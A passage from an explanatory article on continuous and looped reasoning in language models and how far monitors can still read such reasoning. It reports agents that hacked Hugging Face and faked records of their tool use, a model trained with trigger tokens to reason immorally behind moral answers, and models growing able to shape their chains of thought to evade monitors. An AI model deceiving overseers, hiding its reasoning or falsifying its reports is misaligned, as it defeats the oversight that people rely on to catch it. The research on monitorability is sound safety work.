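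Blends are still unfamiliar inputs, and a model that runs on them for too long can start repeating itself. The method therefore ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row. With soft thinking, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B averaged 86.3% on four maths and science tests, compared with 83.8% with ordinary written reasoning, and used 11.6% fewer tokens.

*Thinking Without Words*, a paper from IBM, introduced abstract chain of thought, in which models reason in 64 invented symbols. Training began with random strings of these symbols placed between a written solution and its answer. In this phase, the model could use the solution when processing the symbols, but only the question and the symbols when producing the answer. Anything useful in the solution therefore had to reach the answer through the hidden states at the symbols. In the second phase,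 the model produced symbols from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning rewarded strings that led to good answers.

The method greatly reduced the number of tokens used. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on the competition problems of MATH-500 using an average of 144 tokens, while the same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% using 1,671. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the method scored 50.5% with 174 tokens, compared with 51.5% and 1,382 tokens for reasoning in words. The researchers had switched off Qwen's built-in thinking mode, so the comparison leaves out the longer reasoning the model can produce.

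The symbols made up a smaller share of the reasoning on the 2025 AIME, a harder maths competition. The model scored 24.4%, against 25.6% for written reasoning, but it used 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those could be symbols, so more than 3,300 must have been ordinary text, and a monitor would probably still have had plenty to read.

The order of the symbols matters, although nobody assigned them meanings. Shuffling them lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to its score before this training.

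### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang and colleagues published the newest of these designs, the full-bandwidth transformer, in August 2026. It keeps the written text alongside the hidden states it feeds back. Each new token controls how much of each number in the transformed hidden state reaches the first layer.

In principle this brings back Coconut's training problem, since the input at position 500 depends on the result at 499, and so on back to the start. Wang and colleagues approximate this feedback. They run the whole text through the model in the usual way, shift all the final hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens there, and run the whole text again. Each pass handles every position in parallel. Three passes cover only two steps of feedback, but the loop has to run for hundreds of steps when the model is in use.

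When training used no more than two passes, the loop became unstable if it ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept it stable for 1,000 steps in a billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, but failed in a model of the same size trained on 400 billion. One schedule that worked for the larger training run used three passes throughout the last quarter of training, which raised the total computation to 1.5 times that of a standard model. Generating text was only 2.3% slower than usual.

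The table gives the models' scores after they were trained to follow instructions. The maths scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and the programming scores are the percentage solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
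| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

The full-bandwidth model beat the standard model on every test when both were trained on the same amount of text. But its training used 50% more computation, enough to train the standard model on 600 billion tokens, and there was no standard model trained on that much text to compare it with. The design looks most attractive to a developer who is running out of good text rather than computing power.

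Before instruction training, the full-bandwidth models often wrote shorter solutions, which is consistent with some of the reasoning having moved into the vectors. The effect weakened after instruction training, perhaps because the example solutions came from ordinary written reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes chains of thought harder to monitor. In four maths solutions, however, three passes over the saved text reproduced the KV cache to within about 1.2%. An investigator with the transcript and the model's weights could probably do the same, and might then recover some of the reasoning missing from the text.

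### Whether words waste computation

People who favour continuous reasoning argue that reasoning in words is inefficient. A model uses roughly the same computation on every token, although most tokens in a chain only keep the sentences fluent and a few require hard decisions. Shen and colleagues found that CODI on GPT-2 ran 5.9 times as fast as reasoning in full sentences.

The vector method was only 2.7 times as fast as reasoning in bare arithmetic such as 12 / 4 = 3, which seems the fairer comparison. Training GPT-2 on bare arithmetic instead of sentences cut its chains from 62 tokens to 25 and the time per problem from 0.36 seconds to 0.17, and raised accuracy from 34.8% to 44.1%. People can still read the shorter chains, so much of the saving didn't require vectors.

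Other kinds of reasoning may not be as easy to abbreviate as school arithmetic. OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so tokens that look wasteful to an engineer may help an overseer.

### Whether sampling loses anything important

The KV cache keeps much of the information that a written token leaves out, but the early layers can't access what the late layers computed.

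Wang and colleagues tested this with inputs that gave a required count and a completed count, followed by irrelevant lines and a final colon. They trained a probe on the vector entering the first layer at the colon to tell whether the two counts matched. In normal operation, the probe did no better than chance. When they added the previous position's final hidden state, it was right 99.6% of the time. They caution that information can be present without the model using it. The benchmark scores are better evidence of use, and they were one to three points higher than those of a standard model trained on the same text.

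Abstract chain of thought casts some doubt on how much a wider channel helps. Each symbol comes from a set of 64, so it carries at most 6 bits, less than an ordinary token, yet the models performed nearly as well as with written reasoning. But the models could also use the cached vectors at each symbol when answering, so more than 6 bits per symbol may have reached the answer.

Sampling tokens at random also lets a model attempt a problem several times and choose the most common answer. CODI produces the same thoughts every time it gets the same question, so it can't do this unless someone adds randomness.

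### Whether vectors hold several paths at once

When a model writes "add", it excludes "multiply" for the moment, whereas a vector might keep both possibilities open. Zhang and colleagues support this with a calculation. The probability of reaching an answer is the sum, over every possible next token, of that token's probability times the probability of the answer given that token. Soft thinking replaces this sum with a single pass on a vector that blends the possible tokens.

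The shortcut is accurate only if the model's output for a blend equals the same blend of its outputs for each option alone. Suppose "add" has probability 0.6 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while "multiply" has probability 0.4 and leads to it 10% of the time. The true chance of a right answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A model that treats the blend as if it were "add" would give 0.9.

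In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that real models do something close to the latter. They examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B, comparing what it predicted after a blend with what it predicted after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The predictions after the blend were almost the same as those after the most likely token and usually very different from those after the second most likely. When they built 60/40 blends of two words, traces of both appeared in the first few layers, but those of the word with less weight then faded.

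In tests by Wu and colleagues, plain soft thinking did worse on average than ordinary sampling on all three 32-billion-parameter models. For QwQ-32B, soft thinking averaged 80.1% and ordinary sampling 82.4%. This conflicts with the gain that Zhang and colleagues reported, even though Wu and colleagues used Zhang's software. On the 2024 AIME, QwQ-32B with soft thinking scored 83.3% in Zhang's tests and 76.7% in Wu's, a difference of two problems out of 30, so a change in the results on a few problems could erase such a gain.

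Wu and colleagues got better results by adding random noise to the weights, so that the most likely word didn't always dominate. They report that this beat both plain soft thinking and written reasoning across eight tests. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to soft thinking, repeats the argument for parallel paths but warns that models can't interpret all blends equally well.

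This evidence comes from models trained only on words. Coconut trains a model to use its continuous thoughts, so the model could still learn to consider several routes at once. Theoretical work cited by Hao and colleagues shows that continuous thoughts can encode several paths more efficiently than words on certain tasks. Vectors can therefore support a parallel search, but GPT-2's results with filler tokens suggest that ProsQA didn't require one.

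### How far the methods have scaled

The advantage that SIM-CoT had over written reasoning on GPT-2 disappeared in larger models. Wei and colleagues applied their decoder to CODI on three Llama models and tested them on GSM8K problems. With 1 billion parameters, the model scored 56.1%, against 58.4% for written reasoning. With 3 billion it scored 62.3% against 71.5%, and with 8 billion, 64.1% against 71.7%. Size may not be the only reason, because the two larger models also used about half as many reasoning steps as the smallest. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2%, against 62.6% for written reasoning.

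Coconut itself improved the score very little at that size. Llama 3-8B scored 43.6% with it and 42.2% with no reasoning. Hao and colleagues suspect that long training in language makes it harder for a model to switch to vectors.

Longer problems may be harder still. With six thoughts, the training signal for the first must travel back at least six steps from the answer, and Shen and colleagues expect this to get worse as chains grow. Most GSM8K problems take two to six steps, whereas leading models now write thousands of tokens on a single task.

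In these published tests, the largest models that fed hidden states back in place of words had 8 billion parameters and did school arithmetic. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut and CODI only on models of up to 4 billion. The full-bandwidth transformer, which learns to use the feedback during its initial training, has been tested at up to 1 billion. The main results for abstract chain of thought use models of up to 8 billion, and some supplementary tests use 32 billion. Tests of soft thinking have used the largest models, up to 70 billion, but the method requires no training and, at least in its plain form, mostly follows the word the model would have chosen anyway.

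## Whether continuous thoughts can be read

A continuous thought is a vector, so a monitor has no text to read. However, anyone who runs the model can save that vector, compare it with vectors from thousands of other questions, or overwrite it and see whether the answer changes. An overseer with this access might still detect misbehaviour. Researchers have tested the idea on small models that reason in vectors, and the results depend heavily on the task and on whether the model needs its vectors.

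### Turning vectors into evidence

The simplest tool is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. An ordinary model scores every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one. For each token, it multiplies each number in its final hidden state by the matching number in that token's vector, then adds up the results. Researchers can score tokens against a continuous thought in the same way and list the highest-scoring ones. If the top token is "40", the continuous thought may hold an intermediate result of 40.

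Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary works only where the state's contents line up with single tokens. It can miss ideas that take several tokens to express, and it handles decimals and percentages badly. Some researchers train a translator that adjusts the hidden state before projection. In *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, translators trained on ordinary text worked better on CODI than those trained on its continuous thoughts, which suggests that CODI's vectors are similar in form to the vectors for words.

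Researchers train a probe to answer one question, such as whether the model is following a hint. A simple probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *z* is the continuous thought, *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *z*, *b* is a learned constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the sum in brackets is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88. Setting the weights takes labelled examples. A probe can therefore detect a property that has no obvious word attached to it, but only one that somebody thought to label.

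A trained decoder is a language model that writes out a step of reasoning from a vector. SIM-CoT already has one from its training. A decoder's output is easy to read, but it can be a plausible step that the vector doesn't contain.

None of these tools can establish that the model uses what they find. For that, researchers have to remove or replace the vectors.

### Whether the model needs its vectors

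In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) began with that test. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B to use six continuous thoughts on school arithmetic and on two logic tests, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. They then stopped the reasoning early, after zero to five thoughts, and recorded the point after which the answer no longer changed.

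On the logic tests, the vector models had almost always reached an answer before the first thought. The slowest, CODI on GPT-2, needed an average of 4% of its thoughts to reach an answer on ProsQA. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the same tests. On arithmetic, the vector models needed 23% to 69% of their thoughts.

A model could become more confident in an answer without changing it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the question. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic tests but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

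Coconut and CODI still beat models that answer immediately on ProsQA, but those models had never trained on worked solutions. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues devised a fairer comparison. They trained a single CODI model to answer immediately, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts, depending on markers in the input. Because the three modes share the same weights and training data, any difference in score must come from what happens between question and answer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 this way with Coconut, it scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without continuous thoughts.

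This weakens the claim that Coconut searches several routes at once. Hao and colleagues had based that claim partly on the categories that the vectors ranked highest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top category was the model's final answer, so the answer was probably already fixed. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* also found that Coconut took its answers directly from the question. Models trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts may be different. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work in which such models did search in parallel, but it's unclear whether that holds for models with more than two layers.

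Even on arithmetic, the vectors may help less than the replacement test suggests. In the models with three modes, continuous thoughts changed the arithmetic score by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with immediate answers. Cywinski and colleagues measured a gain of 4.9 points. A model can come to depend on its vectors for work it could have done in a single pass with different training. Most of the reasoning researchers have decoded so far is therefore fairly easy, while the argument for monitoring written reasoning depends on tasks too hard for a single pass.

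### Recovering the arithmetic

Cywinski and colleagues gave CODI 1,000 arithmetic problems built from 20 templates. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth.

The researchers then overwrote these two vectors. Accuracy didn't change when the replacements came from other problems with the same intermediate values, but it dropped when the values differed. Putting a different value into the fifth vector also changed some answers to the number that value implied, and did so much more often than putting in a random vector. This is good evidence that the model uses these numbers, but the vectors aren't the only source of them, because the model can work out part of the solution while reading the question. When the researchers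 blurred the numbers in the question, the continuous thoughts alone brought accuracy back to only about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

Researchers know where each step should appear when problems follow fixed templates. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched a more varied set of 1,194 problems. Their program worked backwards from the answer through a known solution, checking whether each number it needed was among the ten highest-ranked tokens at an earlier vector. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the vectors in that order, matching the expected solution.

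For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting numbers from the question fill any gaps raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under this most lenient rule, but only 8% to 17% without numbers from the question, because their vectors held intermediate results but usually not the numbers used to calculate them. The search ignored plus and minus signs, which the vectors rarely show. As a check, the program also looked for solutions to other problems. Even when it tried five and kept the best match, it found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search wasn't simply matching anything.

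Longer solutions were harder to recover. With Coconut on GPT-2, the recovery rate fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and with CODI it fell from 85% to 20%. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on a different kind of repeated calculation. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Liang and Pan found that CODI stored the intermediate values of short problems but lost the middle ones when there were three or more steps.

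The search found a correct solution less often when the model answered wrongly, in only 24% to 36% of cases, partly because the model had often followed some other solution. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must work out how much she had at the start. The vectors ranked 140 above the correct 60, so the model had apparently added the $40 she received instead of subtracting it. Here the projection helped to explain the mistake, even though the model had not followed the solution the program was looking for.

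To decode reasoning without a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the top-ranked number decoded from each vector and listed calculations that could have produced it. They then changed the question and checked which calculation predicted the new number. In a problem where Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, one vector showed 17. That could be 22 − 5, or 5 + 22 − 10, since 10 also appears in the question. The first calculation predicted the new number in all three trials, and the second in only one.

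On 460 suitable problems, this method verified a full chain of steps for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three trials. Requiring each step to pass all three lowered this to 67%. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skipped steps in these cases, which made errors more likely. Alternatively, the steps may have been present in a form the method couldn't detect.

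The method works least well when the answer is wrong, so a chain that fails to decode could serve as a warning. But these are also the cases overseers most need to understand. Decoding did not improve with model size. With Coconut, moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model reduced the share of verified chains by up to 49 percentage points.

### Readable patterns and their causes

A number can appear in a vector even if the model didn't use that vector to compute it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a model that had Coconut's staged training but used learned filler tokens in place of continuous thoughts. On ProsQA, the filler-token model still produced the pattern that looks like a parallel search. On arithmetic, projection found correct intermediate values more often in the filler-token model than in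 CODI, although the filler-token model solved 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%.

Removing the thoughts had mixed effects. Coconut's arithmetic score fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%, but a Coconut variant trained on a random mix of stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1%. Coconut's ProsQA score barely fell, though its answers did change when Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in its vectors that most affected its training error. This suggests the vectors had some influence, but normally too little to matter. The researchers warn of "false interpretability", where a monitor follows a readable pattern that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Cywinski and colleagues' overwriting tests are less open to this objection, because changing a stored value changed some answers to the number the new value implied.

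In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and call Coconut's thoughts uninterpretable placeholders. When they swapped thoughts between exam questions on Llama 3 8B, accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning cut it from 62.8% to 43.4%. They also altered the model's internal states to make it answer harmful requests. This worked 50% of the time on the hidden states of written reasoning and 5% on continuous thoughts. On Qwen 2.5 7B the difference was small, 11.9% against 9.6%.

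"Placeholder" seems a fair description of the thoughts in these tests, but it doesn't fit the arithmetic results. Zhang and colleagues had first trained their models on PrOntoQA, one of the logic tests on which continuous thoughts turned out to do nothing, so the models may never have learned to rely on them.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear formula applied to continuous thoughts could closely approximate the hidden states from matching written steps, and they call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning. Small edits to the thoughts, aimed at the correct answer, flipped between 21.5% and 24.1% of answers, but removing every thought flipped only 10.7%. Moving a complete set of thoughts into another question flipped 2.5%, while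 moving written reasoning flipped 95%. If the thoughts were a faithful record of the reasoning behind each answer, replacing them should have changed many more answers.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared how well monitors could tell when four versions of Llama 3.2 1B had relied on a hint. One version answered immediately, one after written reasoning, and two after continuous thoughts, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT.

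Each question came with a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The researchers also ran every question without the hint, and counted a model as relying on it if the model's answer changed to the hinted one when the hint was present. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. The hint always gave the correct answer, because a model that repeats a wrong hint has almost certainly relied on it, and people could see that without a monitor.

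CODI did not tend to follow these hints at first. On arithmetic, adding a correct hint lowered its accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all four models to use hints and saved versions at different stages of training, from ones that relied on hints occasionally to ones that relied on them almost always.

The table gives the average AUROC. The monitors trained on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, and ECQA, a common-sense test. SVAMP and SIQA are new tests of the same kinds. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported scores and changes, and are accurate to within about 0.01. All the text monitors had the question and the answer, and some had additional text. The probe read the hidden states at the answer.

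| Model and monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer: text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immediate answer: probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning: text, including reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: text | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: text and vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
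| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: text | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: text and vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: text and decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8K, vocabulary projection nearly made up for the missing text. Written arithmetic is easy to monitor because a model that follows a hint often gives an answer that contradicts its own calculation. For instance, it may calculate 90 / 7.5 = 12 and then answer 13. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of the runs that relied on a hint and 4% of the others.

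On the common-sense questions, which allow many plausible arguments for the same answer, the corresponding rates were 26% and 7%. When the researchers forced a mismatch by giving the hint-reliant runs reasoning from random other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Decoding the vectors helped little on these questions. Projection on CODI mostly returned fragments such as "typically" and "especially", and SIM-CoT's decoder began every line with "People".

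Changing the test lowered probe scores most for continuous thoughts on common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing, and CODI's from 0.91 to 0.74. The probe for written reasoning fell by only 0.05. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words or vectors. That conclusion fits the original tests better than the new common-sense questions, where scores clearly fell more for the models with continuous thoughts.

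It is also unclear how much these monitors learned about reasoning. The probe worked very well on the model that answered immediately, which had no intermediate reasoning to read. At the highest levels of reliance, the models gave the hinted answer more than nine times out of ten. Relying on the hint was then nearly the same as being unable to solve the problem alone, so a monitor could score well by learning which questions were hard for the model.

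In one test, the researchers monitored only the reasoning. On arithmetic, probes on the continuous thoughts did better than text monitors that read projections of those thoughts, but when the reasoning was written out, text monitors mostly did better. Scores on common-sense questions were generally lower for both.

### Detecting hidden intent

Following a correct hint is harmless. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee of Stanford tried to detect something closer to bad intent using MoralChain, a set of 12,000 everyday social situations, each with one line of reasoning that follows the relevant social norm and another that considers deception or harm. Ramjee trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 to respond to two special tokens, [T] and [O]. With [T] alone, the model reasoned immorally but gave a moral answer. With both tokens, it gave an immoral answer, while [O] alone had no effect.

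The training worked. The model chose the moral action 94.2% of the time with neither token, 91.7% with [T] alone and 93.8% with [O] alone, but only 12.4% with both. Ramjee therefore treats the model as "armed" whenever [T] is present, since adding [O] would bring out the harmful answer.

Ramjee trained probes to distinguish runs with both tokens from runs with [O] alone, then tested whether they could separate runs with [T] alone from runs with neither, where the answers were nearly always moral. At the first continuous thought, the probe was right 89.4% of the time (AUROC 0.951). By the sixth, its accuracy was 58.3% (AUROC 0.651). Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the first few vectors.

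The probe might instead have detected a trace of the [T] token itself, since in both comparisons [T] was present on one side and absent on the other. That trace could fade over six thoughts without the model suppressing any plan. A second token that the model had learned to ignore would have been a useful control. The experiment still shows that two runs can have the same moral answer and detectably different vectors, but it doesn't establish that the difference is an intention.

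### Evidence from a larger model

The largest model in these studies is DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters. The vectors it passes between drafts are blends of token vectors, so they start out closer to language than Coconut's. Engels and colleagues found that keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% preserved the model's performance. Even in the earliest drafts, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled the final wording at or near the same position. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also worked, but many of them had no clear meaning, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these unclear tokens carried hidden reasoning.

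On OpenAI's test suite, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma 4 model, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. This may be partly because it writes long answers one block at a time, and each finished block is available as ordinary text for the next. The comparison left out misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test available for it.

The final text can omit a step that the drafts contain, so a monitor would need the drafts to see it. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence similar to Fibonacci's, replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on a design that pushes the vectors towards ordinary words. They expect that different training, or extensive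 reinforcement learning that rewards only results, could make such vectors much harder to read.

### Whether vectors could be easier to read at scale

The essay *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that very large models might be safer if they reasoned in vectors. It assumes that written reasoning will become unreadable as training intensifies. Overseers would then have to interpret long strings of tokens whose private meanings depend on one another. If a single vector represents a whole idea, a good tool might translate it without reference to the others. Reasoning in vectors would also be less like the model's public writing, so training a model to sound agreeable would be less likely to change how it thinks. The author is about 80% confident that the main claim is false.

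The arithmetic results give this some support, since single vectors often held complete intermediate results. Tools that describe hidden states in words, such as natural language autoencoders, might extend this beyond numbers. But it's uncertain whether a model would keep to one idea per vector. A commenter on the essay doubted that continuous thoughts compress ideas in this way. The commenter also pointed out that writing makes a model pass through states people can understand, and that without writing, the underlying procedure could stay as tangled as training left it. However, most computation in ordinary models already happens between written tokens, so researchers need better ways of reading vectors either way.

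The evidence comes from much simpler systems than those the argument is about. Apart from DiffusionGemma, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the clearest results came from models with 1 billion or fewer. Coconut and CODI also learned from worked solutions in text, which probably encouraged their vectors to follow the same steps. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with no written examples, could develop stranger representations that projection can't decode.

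Researchers could also check their decoding of school arithmetic against known solutions. There is no standard solution to check against when an agent spends a day repairing software, and the agent's important decisions may not correspond to single numbers or words. If such a model planned sabotage, a probe would help only if developers had anticipated the behaviour, collected realistic examples and trained the probe well enough that it still worked in new situations. The common-sense results suggest that the last condition is hard to meet even for something as simple as following a hint.

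These experiments show that monitoring can be possible without text. The developer of a frontier model that reasoned in continuous thoughts could repeat the stopping and replacement tests to find out whether its monitors were reading vectors that the model used. Outside auditors can check written reasoning from a transcript, but they would need access to the model's internals to run these tests.

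## Doing more between written words: looped models and shorter chains

The strongest commercial models still reason in text, but developers can get them to write less of it. They can run some of the model's layers several times before each token, so that the model does more computation without writing it down, or reward short chains of thought during training. Either way, a monitor still gets an ordinary transcript, but it contains less of the model's reasoning.

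### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, sends each hidden state through some of its layers more than once before it picks a token. Suppose a model has 48 layers and runs the middle 24 twice. Each token passes through 12 + 24 + 24 + 12 = 72 layers, but the developer stores the weights of only 48. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

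Looped models also avoid the one-thought-at-a-time training that slowed Coconut. Training can run the first pass on every token in a text at once, then do the same for the second pass, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes two rounds instead of 1,000. But the hidden reasoning is also shorter, because two passes at most double the number of layers between one written token and the next.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes the best-known recent looped model. It has only eight layers. Two read the input, four form a core that repeats, and two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 repeats, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core receives the original input again on every repeat, so the input isn't lost as the loop runs. The number of repeats varied at random during training, which lets a user choose how many to run on a given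 problem.

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) traces the idea of looped models from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models such as ByteDance's Ouro and the open-weight Nanbeige4.2-3B. Raschka's piece also appeared in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*.

Engineers can also add loops to a finished model. Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, repeated 16 middle layers of the open model Qwen4-35B-A3B using a 22.8-megabyte add-on, without changing the model's weights. The model then solved 66.7% of LiveCodeBench programming problems, up from 48.3%. Its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose to 93.3% and 90.0%, but it solved only two more problems in one year and one more in the other, so the programming result is the stronger evidence.

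On the 2025 AIME, the looped model also used 13.9% fewer tokens. Some written steps may have moved into the loops, or the model may have made fewer mistakes and had less to correct. The argument about GPT-6 Astra has the same ambiguity.

### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. According to the report, the technique made models reveal less of their thinking. This wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but people inside OpenAI and across the industry worried that developers might take the technique much further.

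Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a string of expletives. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, had expected AI systems to be misaligned. But he had counted on their chains of thought to provide plenty of evidence of the misalignment, which might have persuaded companies and governments to act.

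Greenblatt accepted that Astra probably used limited looping and would still depend on written reasoning, but worried more about later models, because a developer with a working looped model can keep adding loops. Greenblatt had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Some of those agents had faked records of their tool use. Greenblatt argued that with enough unwritten reasoning, they could have built an elaborate false story without any sign of it in their chains of thought.

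About four hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

This reassured some of the critics. Larsen called it great news and now thought the increase in opaque serial depth was minor. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom. Hashim reports that others objected to any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance, because they thought no company should be the first to break the norm against it. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 warning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the warning included a request that developers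 report on this property.

Pachocki's number is hard to interpret. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in GPT-4 or Astra, so outsiders can't check the comparison. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 could have twice as many layers and no loops, or the same layers run twice. It would also be about where Redwood's trend of 22% a year leads, since GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra:

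1.22³·⁵ ≈ 2.0

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra may be no deeper than expected for a 2026 model, with or without loops. But the figure doesn't help much to explain why Astra is harder to monitor than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Explaining that would require comparing the two models.

The claim that OpenAI used recurrent depth rests on *The Information*'s report. Pachocki didn't deny it, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI pointed it to Pachocki's post. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, denied that Astra used neuralese, the popular name for reasoning in vectors. Tomek Korbak, who was also at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest days in AI so far, and that this day hadn't come. He presumably didn't count a few loops as recurrence.

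Outsiders still don't know which of Astra's layers repeat, if any, how often they repeat, or how the loops store their results. The storage method matters because some ways of sharing the KV cache let hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that monitorability fell, so the decline is not in dispute. The model wrote shorter chains and had also become much better at controlling what they contained.

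OpenAI had measured this ability in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Its test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The test assumes that a model that can't follow such instructions would also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

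The leading models OpenAI tested followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the chain that they were failing and then continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat better control, but control got worse as models reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on maths reduced one open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that control over the chain was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring for now.

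Six months later, Astra's results looked very different. The system card compares chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

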